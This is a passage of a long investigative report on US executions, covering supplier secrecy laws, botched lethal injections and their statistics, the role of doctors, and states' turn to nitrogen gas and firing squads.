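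He objected that "just because I'm not aware of it doesn't mean it doesn't exist". He was partly right, because nobody can attack a pharmacy whose name is secret. But several names did become public, and the response was angry messages, protests and lawsuits. When a court required Mississippi to list the harm its supplier had suffered, the state could cite only legal costs and the fact that the pharmacy had been "disparaged as an herbal remedy shop". Tennessee conceded in 2018 that it had no evidence of opponents trying to impede its purchases.

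Courts disagreed about how much proof of harm a state needed to keep a supplier's name secret. Gregory Frost, the federal judge in the Ohio case, accepted Cunningham's view and would not let prisoners' lawyers see the name even in confidence. He counted exposure to lawsuits among the harms that secrecy could prevent. Texas required a threat of physical harm, not just lost business. An appeals court there found the evidence insufficient, but in 2019 the Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling and let the state keep the name secret.

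The second reason has much better support. In 2013 a Texas pharmacy demanded its drugs back after its name came out, complaining of a "firestorm" of calls, emails and bad reviews. The Apothecary Shoppe stopped supplying execution drugs when Taylor sued. A St. Louis reporter quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review thought the real reason for secrecy was that people whose names were public "wouldn't want to do it". States often admitted this. Arizona argued that disclosure would deter suppliers, and Hines treated their possible refusal as a reason to uphold Georgia's act.

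This reason applies to pharmacies that want to sell drugs for executions, but not to manufacturers that refuse. Leo Daughtry, the legislator behind North Carolina's secrecy law, said he wanted to protect drug makers from demonstrators. But in 2017 the drug makers Fresenius Kabi and Sandoz asked a court to make Ohio disclose its records so they could find out whether the state had their products. Under secrecy, a state could override a manufacturer's refusal without the manufacturer knowing.

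Later events in Idaho and South Carolina suggest that secrecy helps states find suppliers. Both states were already withholding their sources, Idaho under a regulation and South Carolina under its reading of an older law, but sellers evidently wanted a firmer guarantee. Idaho passed a secrecy statute in 2022 and obtained pentobarbital the following year. South Carolina, which had not executed anyone since 2011, passed its statute in May 2023, announced in September that it had pentobarbital, and resumed executions a year later. At least 15 states, including these two, have passed such statutes since 2011. At least 20 states now keep this information secret, counting those that rely on older laws or policies and excluding Virginia, which abolished the death penalty in 2021.

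## 2006 to 2024: teams without doctors and the record of botched injections

Baum listed botched executions as evidence that prisoners need doctors, and Nelson and Ashby later made the same argument. Their evidence was thin, because few detailed accounts existed of who was on the team in those executions and what they did. Between 2006 and 2024, investigators, pathologists and reporters examined a series of failures much more closely.

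In December 2006, the team executing Angel Diaz in Florida pushed the needles through his veins and into the flesh behind them. He kept moving, needed a second dose and took more than 30 minutes to die, according to *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024), a study by Reprieve, a legal charity that opposes the death penalty. The corrections department blamed his liver for the delay until an autopsy found nothing wrong with it.

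### Who does the work

Jay Chapman, who dictated the first lethal injection law in 1977, told Human Rights Watch in 2006, "I never knew we would have complete idiots injecting these drugs." He added that states now seemed to have them.

Most states that publish their requirements ask for a job title. Florida's warden chooses people with "sufficient training and experience", and the policy suggests paramedics, EMTs, nurses or doctors without setting a minimum number of years. Kentucky requires one year of experience, which can be as a medical assistant or phlebotomist, according to Capital Punishment UK's *Kentucky Lethal Injection Protocol*. Idaho requires three years. Texas pays its drug team, whose members are not prison employees, and requires only one of them to have any medical certificate. In Alabama, prisoners' lawyers were still trying to find out the team's qualifications in November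 2022.

A job title is weak evidence of skill with a catheter. Phlebotomists draw blood and remove the needle after a minute or two, whereas an execution needs a tube that stays in place while someone in another room pushes large volumes of drug through it. When Idaho was about to execute Paul Rhoades, papers filed in the Ninth Circuit (2011) argued that none of the credentials on the state's list required experience starting an intravenous line. In *Rhoades v. Reinke* (2011), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho was satisfied with how the state chose and trained its team, and refused a stay.

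States' rehearsal requirements vary more than their credential requirements. NPR reported that Idaho's medical team had to attend at least ten training sessions a year, the same number that Kentucky required when the Supreme Court approved its protocol in *Baze v. Rees*. Arizona required one session before an execution, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. Even ten sessions may not help much with bad veins, since the volunteers that teams practice on are presumably healthier than a prisoner in his seventies.

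Texas's execution team gets far more practice on real prisoners than Idaho's, an advantage not reflected in any protocol. Texas carried out eight executions in 2023 alone. When Idaho tried to execute Thomas Creech, it had not carried out an execution since 2012. Texas has not always been well organised, however. In 2021 it executed Quintin Jones with no reporters present because nobody fetched them, and staff told investigators about "a lot of unwritten procedures", according to the ACLU's *Documents Reveal Confusion and Lack of Training in Texas Execution*.

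A team with a doctor can use veins that most other teams can't. Missouri's surgeon, Alan Doerhoff, routinely used the femoral vein in the groin. According to Human Rights Watch, the operator numbs the skin, puts a large needle into the vein, threads a wire through the needle, withdraws the needle, slides the catheter along the wire and stitches it in place. In 2006 no other state was known to do this. Teams in other states began with the arms, and a protocol might include little guidance on what to do if that failed.

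### Romell Broom, Ohio, 2009

On 15 September 2009, Ohio's execution team spent two hours looking for a vein in Romell Broom, who was 53. They tried 18 places on his arms and legs. Reprieve reports that he grimaced, covered his face and appeared to sob.

The execution team had no doctor. The Ohio Supreme Court's later decision in *State v. Broom* (2016) records that officials called in a part-time prison physician from outside the team. She tried once to insert a needle near the ankle and also failed. Broom said that the needle struck bone. The governor then stopped the execution.

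The court ruled 4–3 that Ohio could try again, reasoning that the execution had not begun because no lethal drug had entered Broom's body. The state set new dates but never made a second attempt, and he died in prison in December 2020.

### Clayton Lockett, Oklahoma, 2014

Oklahoma planned to execute Clayton Lockett and Charles Warner on the evening of 29 April 2014. Two doctors had declined to attend, and a third had agreed only days earlier. He told the warden, Anita Trammell, that he was "just filling in" and didn't know why he had said yes. The Americus Times-Recorder's *Lockett case shows dilemma of doctors involved in executions* (2015), which draws on investigators' interviews, reports that he expected only to check that the prisoners were unconscious and pronounce them dead. He had chosen not to find out which drugs the prison would use.

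Oklahoma's Department of Public Safety interviewed more than 100 people for its report on Lockett's execution. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *State Releases Summary of Lockett Execution Investigation* (2014), attempts to place an intravenous line began at 5:27 p.m. and lasted 51 minutes. A paramedic with more than 20 years' experience got a line into Lockett's left arm on the first try but had no tape to secure it, and the line failed before the paramedic could get any. Two more attempts on that arm failed.

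The doctor then tried the jugular vein in the neck. Some blood flowed back, a good sign, but the vein gave out. He tried the vein under the left collarbone, without the ultrasound machine that would have helped him find it, and failed again. Meanwhile, the paramedic tried Lockett's right arm three times and then his right foot twice.

The remaining option was the femoral vein, in the groin. The doctor wanted a needle at least two inches long, but the longest one available at the prison was an inch and a quarter, and he had never used one that short on that vein. The prison had a kit for placing central lines, but he didn't think of using it in the groin.

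Trammell had a sheet laid over Lockett's groin to preserve his dignity, but it also hid the IV line that she would normally have watched. Some minutes after the executioners injected the sedative, midazolam, the doctor declared Lockett unconscious, and they began injecting the paralytic and the potassium. Lockett moaned and convulsed. The doctor lifted the sheet and found a swelling larger than a golf ball where the drugs had leaked into the surrounding tissue.

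The corrections director, Robert Patton, was outside on the telephone. He asked whether Lockett had received enough of the drugs to kill him, and the doctor said no. Patton then asked whether there was another vein and enough drugs left to finish, and the doctor again said no, Branstetter and Aspinwall reported for the Tulsa World. Patton called off the execution. Inside the chamber, Trammell asked whether they could resuscitate Lockett. The doctor said Lockett would have to go to an emergency room, and somebody said they couldn't do that. Lockett died 43 minutes after the injection began.

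The investigators called the failed line the greatest single factor and concluded that it was already leaking when the team gave the first drug. But they also found that staff had "substantially and correctly" complied with the protocol (News On 6, 2014), which was possible because it required so little of them. The paramedic, the doctor and the three executioners had no formal training for the job. Nobody had a plan for complications. Staff on either side of the chamber wall communicated with coloured pencils and hand signals.

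The condition of Lockett's veins is still disputed. Prison staff who checked them beforehand thought they were good, and an independent autopsy found them in excellent condition, according to PBS's *Oklahoma execution team failed to place IV in Clayton Lockett's vein* (2014). The doctor blamed years of intravenous drug use, which he said Lockett had admitted to him and the paramedic. Lockett had also cut his arms with a razor blade that morning, according to Verdict's *What Oklahoma Did to Clayton Lockett Ten Years Ago* (2024). The first line did go in, however, and tape to hold it in place might have prevented everything that followed.

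Lockett's family sued the governor, prison officials and the doctor, whom the court papers call John Doe. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Estate of Lockett v. Fallin*.

### Alabama, 2018 to 2022

Doyle Hamm's lawyers had warned Alabama that cancer and its treatment had left him with no usable veins. A court-ordered examination found usable veins in his legs, so the execution team tried those on 22 February 2018. *Alabama's Recent Botched Executions and Execution Attempts*, by the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal group that represents prisoners, describes two people working on one leg each until they announced that they could not get a line. Different staff then put a needle into his groin about six times and hit the femoral artery. The state gave up after about two and a half hours. The corrections commissioner said he "wouldn't necessarily characterize what we had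 tonight as a problem". Hamm later passed blood in his urine, a sign that a needle had gone into his bladder or prostate.

Three execution attempts in a row went wrong in 2022. Joe Nathan James was due to die at 6 p.m. on 28 July, but witnesses did not enter the viewing room until about 9 p.m. His eyes were closed, and he said nothing when the warden asked for his last words. The corrections department said it had strictly followed its protocol.

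Bruenig (2022), a journalist at The Atlantic, attended a private autopsy of James that Reprieve paid for, and saw puncture marks on his hands, wrists and arm and several cuts at the inner elbow. Two pathologists who saw her photographs thought the deepest cut could be from an attempted cutdown, in which the operator slices the skin open to expose a vein. Alabama's protocol does not mention cutdowns, and the state denied doing one. It never offered another explanation for the cuts, although its own autopsy report listed them. Zivot, who was also at the autopsy, suspected that staff had sedated James with an injection into the muscle. The department denied this too, and the evidence for it is weaker, mainly marks away from any known vein and James's silence.

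On 22 September the team tried to execute Alan Miller, who weighed 350 pounds. Miller told Bruenig that three men in scrubs spent 60 to 90 minutes putting needles into his arms, hands and one foot, using a guard's mobile phone as a light. One began tapping the veins in his neck, but then somebody knocked on the window and the men left. Staff had tilted the table upright, and Miller hung from its straps for about 20 minutes before anyone told him that the state had postponed his execution.

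Alabama tried to execute Kenneth Smith on 17 November. The courts had left the state only 100 minutes before the death warrant expired at midnight. The commissioner, John Hamm, said that the team placed one intravenous line and tried for about an hour to place the backup and then a central line, according to WYSU's *Alabama failed to complete an execution by lethal injection*. Smith's account agrees with this and adds that a man in a clear face mask pushed a large needle in under his collarbone, looking for the vein, while a deputy warden held his head to one side. The man said he had numbed the area, but Smith said the needle felt "like a knife".

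The public doesn't know whether the person who tried to place a central line in Smith was a doctor or someone who should not have attempted it. Two days before the attempt, a federal judge had ordered Alabama to give Miller's lawyers the names of its executioners. Smith survived, and the state killed him with nitrogen gas in January 2024.

### Thomas Creech, Idaho, 2024

Creech was 73 when Idaho's execution team tried and failed to place an IV line in his arms and legs on 28 February 2024. The protocol allowed a central line, but nobody tried to place one. The Idaho Department of Correction said afterwards that it "lacked the appropriate environment" for the procedure. It probably also lacked someone qualified to do it, since the protocol barred the doctor on the premises from helping.

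This failed attempt was more restrained than the Alabama cases because the team worked in front of witnesses and did not move on to Creech's neck or groin.

### How often injections go wrong

Austin Sarat, a professor of law and politics at Amherst College, produced the best-known count of botched executions. He told MLK50, a Memphis news site, that he calls an execution botched if it departs from the official protocol or standard operating procedure. His book *Gruesome Spectacles* (2014) covers 1890 to 2010 and relies largely on newspaper reports.

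| Method | Executions | Botched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 2,721 | 85 | 3.1% |
| Electrocution | 4,374 | 84 | 1.9% |
| Lethal gas | 593 | 32 | 5.4% |
| Firing squad | 34 | 0 | 0% |
| Lethal injection | 1,054 | 75 | 7.1% |
| All methods | 8,776 | 276 | 3.1% |

Lethal injection has the highest rate of botched executions, but the rates for different methods are only roughly comparable. Staff can visibly depart from procedure at many steps of an injection, and hanging has no equivalent to an hour's search for a vein. A prisoner could die slowly in the electric chair even when staff followed the procedure. Reporters in 1900 also noticed and printed different things from reporters in 2000. The firing squad has no recorded failures, but the record covers only 34 executions. If its true failure rate were 3 per cent, there would still be about a one in three chance of no failures in 34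 executions.

Reprieve studied only lethal injections, up to December 2023. It merged four lists of botched executions, including Sarat's, and kept a case only if reports clearly showed at least one of seven signs. These include trouble with the intravenous line, problems with the drugs, evidence that the prisoner was conscious after receiving them, and a halt partway through. Reprieve counted 73 botched executions out of 1,407, or 5.2 per cent. This is slightly fewer than Sarat found, although Reprieve covered 13 more years and 353 more executions. The two rates therefore can't show whether injections were getting better or worse.

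Both counts probably miss cases. Reprieve did not search the records of executions missing from all four of its lists, and several states do not let witnesses watch the team insert the IV lines.

Reprieve also found that states botched 37 of 465 executions of Black prisoners (8 per cent) and 28 of 780 executions of white prisoners (just under 4 per cent). The odds of a botched execution were therefore about 2.3 times as high for Black prisoners. After adjusting for age and sex, Reprieve found the odds were 220 per cent higher, or 3.2 times as high.

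The study does not explain the difference. Trouble with veins was about equally common in the botched executions of Black and white prisoners, so it does not seem to be the reason. The paramedic who failed to get a working line into Lockett claimed that Black people have smaller veins, which has no scientific basis. Reprieve's published description mentions no adjustment for the state or the year, and some states botch far more executions than others, which could account for part of the gap. Differences between states can't easily explain the gap within a single state, but the numbers for each state are very small. In Georgia, six of the seven botched executions were of Black prisoners, in Oklahoma five of six, and in Arkansas three of four.

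The effect of age is easier to explain, because veins become harder to enter as people get older. Reprieve found that each extra year raised the odds of a botched execution by 6 per cent. Prisoners in its data were 43 on average when executed, while the men executed in 2026 averaged 59. If the 6 per cent holds at older ages, that 16-year difference multiplies the odds by about two and a half, and the odds for a man of Creech's age are nearly six times those for a man of 43.

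### Fluid in the lungs

An injection that looks uneventful may still be painful. Around 2016 Zivot obtained autopsy reports on prisoners executed in Georgia to check the drug levels in their blood. He showed the reports to Mark Edgar, a pathologist, who noticed that the lungs were unusually heavy. They were full of fluid, a condition called pulmonary oedema, which makes a conscious person feel that they are drowning. NPR then collected more than 200 autopsies from several states for its investigation *Gasping for Air* (2020) and found signs of oedema in 84 per cent of them, whichever drugs the state had used.

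Fluid collects in the lungs while blood is still circulating, so these prisoners did not die at once. Some also had froth in their airways, which forms when a person keeps breathing through the fluid. The most likely cause of the fluid is the drugs themselves, which are concentrated and acidic or alkaline enough to damage the lungs' small blood vessels.

An autopsy, like the blood levels in the *Lancet* study of 2005, can't establish whether the prisoner was awake. A prisoner given five grams of pentobarbital into a vein is probably too deeply unconscious to feel anything. The argument that prisoners suffer is stronger for midazolam, a sedative that does not relieve pain. A federal judge in Ohio accepted that argument in January 2019 and compared the sensation of oedema to waterboarding. An appeals court disagreed later that year, holding that the pain was not severe enough to make the method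 unconstitutional. By then Governor Mike DeWine had stopped Ohio's executions because of the first ruling, and the state has not carried out any since 2018.

A doctor on the team would make little difference to the fluid, because it appears when the drugs are delivered correctly, and a well-placed line only makes correct delivery more likely.

### Did the doctors' refusal cause the failures?

States that want doctors at executions and doctors who want to attend them have reason to say that the absence of doctors caused botched injections. The claim is plausible for one kind of failure. If a team can't find a usable vein in the prisoner's limbs and has nobody able to place a central line, it must either stop or let someone unskilled try. Dr. A rescued an execution at this point, and Creech's execution might have gone ahead with a doctor like him on the team.

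Only about three-fifths of the botched executions in Reprieve's study involved trouble with the intravenous line. The others involved problems such as bad drugs, unexpected reactions or a prisoner who seemed to be awake. An anaesthetist might have prevented some of those, particularly the last, but states rarely wanted one in charge.

Doctors were also present at some of the worst failures. One tried and failed to place a line in Broom, another placed the line that failed in Lockett, and in 2026 a doctor in Tennessee could not place a central line in Tony Carruthers. These cases show that a doctor's presence does not guarantee a working line. It matters whether the doctor places lines like these regularly, and whether the room has an ultrasound machine and the right needle. The cases do not show that doctors are no use. Teams call on a doctor after everyone else has failed, so doctors are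 disproportionately present at the most difficult executions.

Comparing states suggests that doctors' refusal to take part was not the main cause of failed injections. The AMA's rule is the same in Texas as in Alabama, and Texas requires only very modest qualifications for its execution team. Yet Alabama has halted three injections since 2018 because it could not establish the intravenous lines it needed, while Texas, which executes far more people than any other state, does not appear among the states that have had to do so. One possible explanation is that the Texas team has had more practice. Alabama also made the task harder for itself by using warrants that expired at midnight when appeals ran late into the evening.

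This comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody outside the prison knows who was on either team. A proper test would need the credentials of the people who inserted the lines at every execution, successful or failed, and each prisoner's age and health. States hold that information, but their secrecy statutes keep it from researchers. No controlled study has compared teams with and without doctors.

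Economists call it adverse selection when the terms on offer in a market drive away good sellers and leave the bad ones, especially when the buyer can't tell them apart. Executions look like such a market. A doctor with a good practice and a hospital post has much more to lose by taking part than one whom hospitals have already turned away. Doerhoff, with his malpractice record, fits the pattern well, as does the unlicensed nurse Lain described. Mother Jones' *Autopsy Shows Just How Royally Oklahoma Screwed Up Clayton Lockett's Execution* (2014) suggested the same about Oklahoma's team, at a time when officials had said that a phlebotomist placed Lockett's line and then said that it was an EMT.

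Some participants don't fit the pattern of adverse selection. The paramedic at Lockett's execution had two decades of experience, Missouri's M3 was a board-certified anaesthesiologist, and Dr. A specialised in critical care. The known bad cases also come mostly from lawsuits, and lawyers look hardest at teams that have made mistakes. Adverse selection probably happens, but its extent is unknown. Secrecy makes it worse, because hospitals and licensing boards that might know about a doctor's record can't warn the state if they don't know it has hired that doctor.

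The record of Lockett's execution suggests that refusal can also do harm when the person who accepts is competent. The doctor took the job reluctantly and late, on the understanding that he would do very little. He therefore had no reason to ask beforehand about needles, ultrasound or Lockett's veins, and he preferred not to know about the drugs. During the execution, he ended up looking for a vein in Lockett's neck. Dr. A became involved by similar steps. A profession that forbids the work but can't prevent it may end up with members who do it unprepared. Opponents of executions can fairly answer that the state chose to go ahead with such a doctor and could have stopped when two others declined.

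Whether these failures are evidence for or against refusal also depends on how failure is defined. Both Sarat and Reprieve count a halted execution as botched. If a skilled doctor had put a central line into Creech, his execution would not have counted as botched, and he would be dead. He went through most of an hour of needles and ate what he thought was his last meal, but a prisoner might well prefer that to a smooth execution. Baum's argument, which is about pain, is strongest for prisoners like Lockett and Diaz, whom the state killed anyway.

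### What the states changed

Ohio responded to Broom's ordeal by adding a backup method that did not require a vein. When it adopted a single anaesthetic in November 2009, it also planned for an injection of midazolam and a painkiller into a large muscle, which almost anyone can give. The state never used the backup, although it later injected the same two drugs into Dennis McGuire's veins.

Oklahoma's investigators made eleven recommendations. They called for someone with proper medical training to stay in the chamber and watch the IV line, formal training for everyone involved, ultrasound equipment, a spare set of drugs, and a call to the governor about a postponement if the team had no line after an hour. KGOU's *Department of Public Safety Turns Over Documents Related To Oklahoma Executions* (2014) reported that the state had renovated its death chamber within months. The next execution,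 Warner's in January 2015, still used the wrong drug.

In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey paused executions after the failed attempt to execute Smith and told the corrections department to review itself, which took three months. Commissioner Hamm reported in February 2023 that the department had added medical staff to its pool, bought equipment and held more rehearsals, but he did not explain publicly what had gone wrong. The most important change was the state Supreme Court's decision to let the governor set a period longer than a single day for an execution. This removed the midnight deadline that had halted the executions of Miller and Smith, so a team that can't find a vein now has more time to keep looking.

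Idaho's director of correction can "revise, suspend, or rescind any procedural steps, at any time" without a public hearing, according to the Idaho Department of Correction (2024). In October 2024 the department issued a protocol with new qualifications for the medical team. It had built a preparation room next to the death chamber over the summer. If the team leader decides there that the limbs are unsuitable for an IV line, "a qualified physician will establish a central line", according to a department statement quoted by Idaho Reports (2024). East Idaho News' *Idaho prison system revises execution policy after failed lethal injection in February* lists the neck, chest and upper thigh as the permitted sites.

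Idaho's protocol now depends on finding a doctor who will break the AMA's rule at the hardest point of the procedure.

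## 2015 to 2026: gas and firing squads as ways to need fewer clinicians

Within a year of adding a doctor to its execution protocol, Idaho passed a law making the firing squad its main method. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. Neither method requires staff to access a vein, the hardest clinical task in an execution, but staff still have to do some things that the AMA forbids doctors to do.

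### Prisoners have to name another method

In June 2015, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Glossip v. Gross* gave prisoners a reason to suggest gas or the firing squad themselves. Five justices adopted Chief Justice Roberts's test from *Baze v. Rees*, which requires prisoners who claim that a method of execution is unconstitutionally painful to name a workable alternative that is significantly less painful.

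Richard Glossip and other Oklahoma prisoners had objected to the sedative midazolam and proposed thiopental or pentobarbital instead. They lost partly because Oklahoma had tried to buy those drugs and failed. Drug makers' refusal to supply them counted against the prisoners, as doctors' refusal to take part had counted against the prisoners in *Baze* who wanted an anaesthesiologist. A prisoner had a stronger case if the proposed alternative needed neither doctors nor drug makers.

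Russell Bucklew, who had murdered a man in Missouri, had a disease that caused blood-vessel tumours to grow in his head, neck and throat. He proposed that the state execute him with nitrogen instead of pentobarbital. Nitrogen kills by replacing the oxygen in the air a person breathes. His expert, the anaesthesiologist Joel Zivot, testified that while pentobarbital was taking effect, Bucklew would be half-conscious and unable to keep the tumours from blocking his breathing, and would feel that he was suffocating. Missouri's lawyer replied that no protocol for nitrogen existed and no state had ever tried it (The Intercept, 2019).

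The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Bucklew by five votes to four in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that Bucklew's nitrogen proposal was not detailed enough for Missouri to carry out easily and quickly, and that the state could legitimately choose not to be the first to try a new method. He also found no evidence that Bucklew would suffer for significantly longer with pentobarbital than with nitrogen.

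Medical ethics had made that evidence harder to get. Zivot would describe what pentobarbital might do to Bucklew, but he refused to say which method would hurt less. The American Medical Association filed a brief that took neither side but supported his refusal. The association considers testimony used to decide which method would cause less suffering to be participation in an execution.

Sutton points out in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, an article for Wyoming doctors, that AMA Opinion 9.7.3 does not expressly bar doctors from endorsing a method of execution. The AMA inferred that ban, and its brief relied on the Hippocratic tradition and a doctor's undivided loyalty to the patient. The brief also argued that a doctor who endorses one method gives the false impression that executions can be humane.

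This rule is harder on prisoners than on states, because the prisoner has to prove that another method is better, while the state's expert only has to defend the method in use. Zivot's refusal probably did not decide the case, though, because either of Gorsuch's first two reasons would have been enough. The majority did not mention the AMA's brief. Missouri executed Bucklew with pentobarbital that October.

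Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, made the test a little easier to meet. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, he wrote that the alternative "need not be authorized under current state law" and gave the firing squad as an example. SCOTUSblog notes that he cited Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had described that method as having "close to zero risk of a botched execution".

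### Nitrogen

Oklahoma authorised nitrogen in April 2015 for use if lethal injection became unavailable or a court struck it down. Its law is the most direct evidence that a state considered clinicians when it changed methods. Michael Copeland, who taught criminal justice at East Central University in Oklahoma, and two co-authors had advised legislators that nitrogen would be easy to buy and would not require licensed medical professionals.

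The drug shortage mattered more when Oklahoma decided to use nitrogen. Officials announced in 2018 that they would use the gas because they could not get drugs for injections. Two years later they said they had found a supply, and they went back to injection. The state has never executed anyone with nitrogen.

Alabama authorised nitrogen gas in 2018 and was the first state to use it. After the state tried and failed to execute Kenneth Smith by lethal injection in 2022, he sued to prevent a second injection and named nitrogen as his alternative, as *Glossip* required. Alabama then decided to use nitrogen on him, although his lawyers objected to the state's protocol. On 25 January 2024, staff strapped a mask to his face and filled it with the gas.

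The state's lawyers had predicted that Smith would lose consciousness within seconds. Witnesses saw him shake and writhe for about two minutes and then breathe heavily for several more. Steve Marshall, the attorney general, called the execution "textbook". John Hamm, the corrections commissioner, suggested that Smith had held his breath. That would have delayed the effect of the gas, but officials could have foreseen that a prisoner might do it.

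Alabama executed six more men with nitrogen by October 2025, and Louisiana executed one, Jessie Hoffman, that March. No state has used nitrogen in 2026. When the Supreme Court declined to stop Anthony Boyd's execution in Alabama, Sotomayor and two other justices dissented, writing that witnesses at earlier nitrogen executions had seen "apparent consciousness for minutes, not seconds". The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Boyd gasped more than 225 times over 15 minutes that night.

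Hamm has described such movements as involuntary. He may be right about some of them, since people can gasp after losing consciousness. But the dissenters also described prisoners thrashing against their restraints, which is harder to dismiss as involuntary. No court has settled the question after a full trial. The appeals courts that let these executions proceed were ruling on requests for emergency relief.

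Nitrogen executions don't require anyone to insert a catheter, measure a dose or write a prescription, but someone still has to monitor the prisoner's heart. Alabama's protocol keeps the gas flowing for 15 minutes or until five minutes after the electrocardiogram goes flat, whichever is longer. According to NPR, two execution workers attended Smith and a physician then declared him dead. The AMA forbids doctors to monitor the heart or declare death at an execution. The monitoring is easy to give to a guard, who can learn to recognise a flat line.

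An anaesthesiologist who helped with a nitrogen execution would break the AMA's rule but not the American Board of Anesthesiology's execution policy, which covers only lethal injection. The board's worry that lethal injection looks like the start of an operation applies equally to putting a mask on someone strapped to a gurney.

### South Carolina's firing squad

South Carolina turned to the firing squad because it could not get lethal injection drugs. In 2021, ten years after the state's last execution, the legislature added shooting as an option and made the electric chair the default. Secrecy helped the state obtain pentobarbital in 2023, but three prisoners still chose to be shot in 2025: Brad Sigmon in March, Mikal Mahdi in April and Stephen Bryant in November. Sigmon's lawyers said he feared the electric chair and could not choose injection because the state would not tell him enough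 about the drug.

Under the state's protocol, a member of the execution team, who need not be a clinician, places a target over the prisoner's heart. Three prison employees then fire rifles from 15 feet away. The protocol has a doctor examine the prisoner afterward, which is the same forbidden act a doctor performs at a lethal injection.

Witnesses at Mahdi's execution heard him cry out when the bullets hit and groan about 45 seconds later. He kept breathing for more than a minute. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the autopsy found only two of the three intended bullets, and both had missed his heart. The corrections department responded that all three rifles had fired and that two bullets had entered through the same hole.

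The department's explanation could account for the number of wounds but not their position. If the shots were off the heart, either the shooters aimed badly or somebody put the target in the wrong place. Finding the heart doesn't require a medical degree, but a mistake can leave the prisoner to bleed to death while conscious. This happened to Wallace Wilkerson in Utah in 1879, after the Supreme Court had upheld the firing squad in his case. The squad missed his heart, and he bled for nearly 30 minutes.

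Sarat's count of 34 firing squad executions without a failure stopped in 2010, so it does not include Mahdi's. There have been seven firing squad executions since 1977, including Nidal Hasan's this month. If the autopsy means that Mahdi's was botched, the botch rate since 1977 is one in seven, although seven cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Idaho looks for marksmen

Idaho removed the firing squad from its law in 2009 and brought it back in 2023 as a backup. NPR linked the 2023 law, and similar laws in other states, to the difficulty of getting drugs for lethal injection. In 2025, Idaho passed a law making shooting its main method. Luck (2026), in *Idaho releases protocol for execution by firing squad*, connects that change to the state's trouble with injections, including the failure to place an IV line in Thomas Creech. A drug shortage is a poor explanation for the 2025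 law, because Idaho had bought pentobarbital by then.

Doctors' refusal probably contributed to that failure, since nobody tried a central line. But the October 2024 protocol had already provided for a doctor to place central lines, and the legislature could have waited to see whether that worked. Instead, it chose the firing squad, which made that doctor unnecessary in most cases.

Idaho also met with refusals over the firing squad, even while it was only a backup method. By early 2024, contractors had declined to work on the death chamber, according to Josh Tewalt, then the corrections director. His successor, Bree Derrick, said the department's leaders wanted to avoid relying on corrections officers to pull the triggers. They considered a remotely operated system but did not adopt one, according to East Idaho News' *Idaho will soon turn to firing squad executions* (2026). Idaho decided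 to recruit six police volunteers instead. Each must have held a state certificate for at least three years and had no discipline over firearms or use of force in the past year.

The firing squad became Idaho's main method on 1 July 2026, though the state has not used it yet. Three of the volunteers will fire from ten yards. Luck reports that before they fire, the prisoner will receive a mild sedative and the leader of the medical team will attach the target to the prisoner's chest.

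The AMA's list of forbidden acts does not mention targets, but a doctor who attached one would be participating by helping another person cause the death. A doctor who fired one of the rifles would also break the AMA's rule, although Robert Truog would accept a doctor doing so. The sedative raises the same problem as Florida's hydroxyzine. Idaho can at least avoid using a doctor to attach the target. Its last known medical team consisted of nurses and emergency medical technicians, and attaching a target takes much less skill than finding a vein.

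### The federal government

In January 2025 Merrick Garland, President Biden's attorney general, withdrew the federal protocol for executions with pentobarbital. He was not satisfied that the drug spared prisoners unnecessary pain, partly because autopsies had found fluid in the lungs of executed prisoners. On 24 April 2026 his successors ordered the Bureau of Prisons to reinstate the protocol and add other methods, such as the firing squad, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *The Justice Department Takes Actions to Strengthen the Federal Death Penalty*.

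In an accompanying report, the Department of Justice argued that five grams of pentobarbital make a prisoner unconscious within about 30 seconds, usually before any fluid forms. The argument holds only if the drug reaches the bloodstream, so the federal government's main method still depends on people who can place a working IV line.

The report also suggested electrocution and lethal gas. It cited repeated lawsuits over lethal injection and activists' campaigns against drug suppliers as reasons for adding methods, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, but did not cite a shortage of willing clinicians.

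The order may have little effect for now. Biden commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences in 2024, which left three men on the civilian death row. Federal law requires the government to use a method that the sentencing state allows. Only Dylann Roof was sentenced in a state with a firing squad, South Carolina. Robert Bowers was sentenced in Pennsylvania, which uses injection. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev was sentenced in Massachusetts, which has no death penalty, so a judge would have to choose another state's law for his execution. The department has asked Congress to let the attorney general use methods that the sentencing state does not allow.

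Military prisoners come under separate rules. According to *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad* (Slayton, 2026), the Army had planned to carry out its executions at the federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, but it shot Hasan at Fort Hood on the recommendation of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The armed forces had not executed anyone since 1961, before lethal injection existed, so a botched military injection cannot explain the choice of a firing squad.

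The U.S. Army said the squad that executed the Fort Hood shooter had 14 volunteers: an officer in charge, four soldiers with live rounds and nine with blanks. The order to fire came at 1:15 p.m., and the official time of death was 1:17. The Army's announcement did not identify who pronounced him dead. Three other former soldiers remain on the military's death row, according to Pantazi (2026), in *U.S. military executes Fort Hood shooter by firing squad*.

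## 2022 to 2026: Tennessee's protocol, its doctor and two failed executions

Tennessee kept using lethal injection while Idaho and Alabama were turning to other methods. It tried to execute Tony Carruthers in May 2026 and Christa Pike that September, and both survived. Its protocol called for a doctor to place a central line if other staff could not find a vein, and a doctor tried to place one in Carruthers.

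### A review finds untested drugs

Governor Bill Lee called off Oscar Smith's execution on 21 April 2022 because of a "technical oversight" that he did not explain. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Tennessee Officials Fired After Report Reveals Execution Errors* (2023), he paused all executions the next month and had Ed Stanton, a former U.S. attorney, investigate. Stanton reported in December that the state had carried out its seven executions since 2018 without testing the drugs as its protocol required.

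The protocol called for a test for endotoxins, which are fragments of bacteria that can cause fever and shock. But the state never gave the testing pharmacy the protocol, and nobody mentioned endotoxins to the pharmacy until the eve of Smith's execution. Pike's complaint of January 2026, which summarises Stanton's findings, adds that nobody tested the strength of the midazolam used on Billy Ray Irick in 2018. The strength test matters more, because endotoxins have little time to do harm during an execution, but a weak sedative could leave a prisoner awake when the paralytic is injected.

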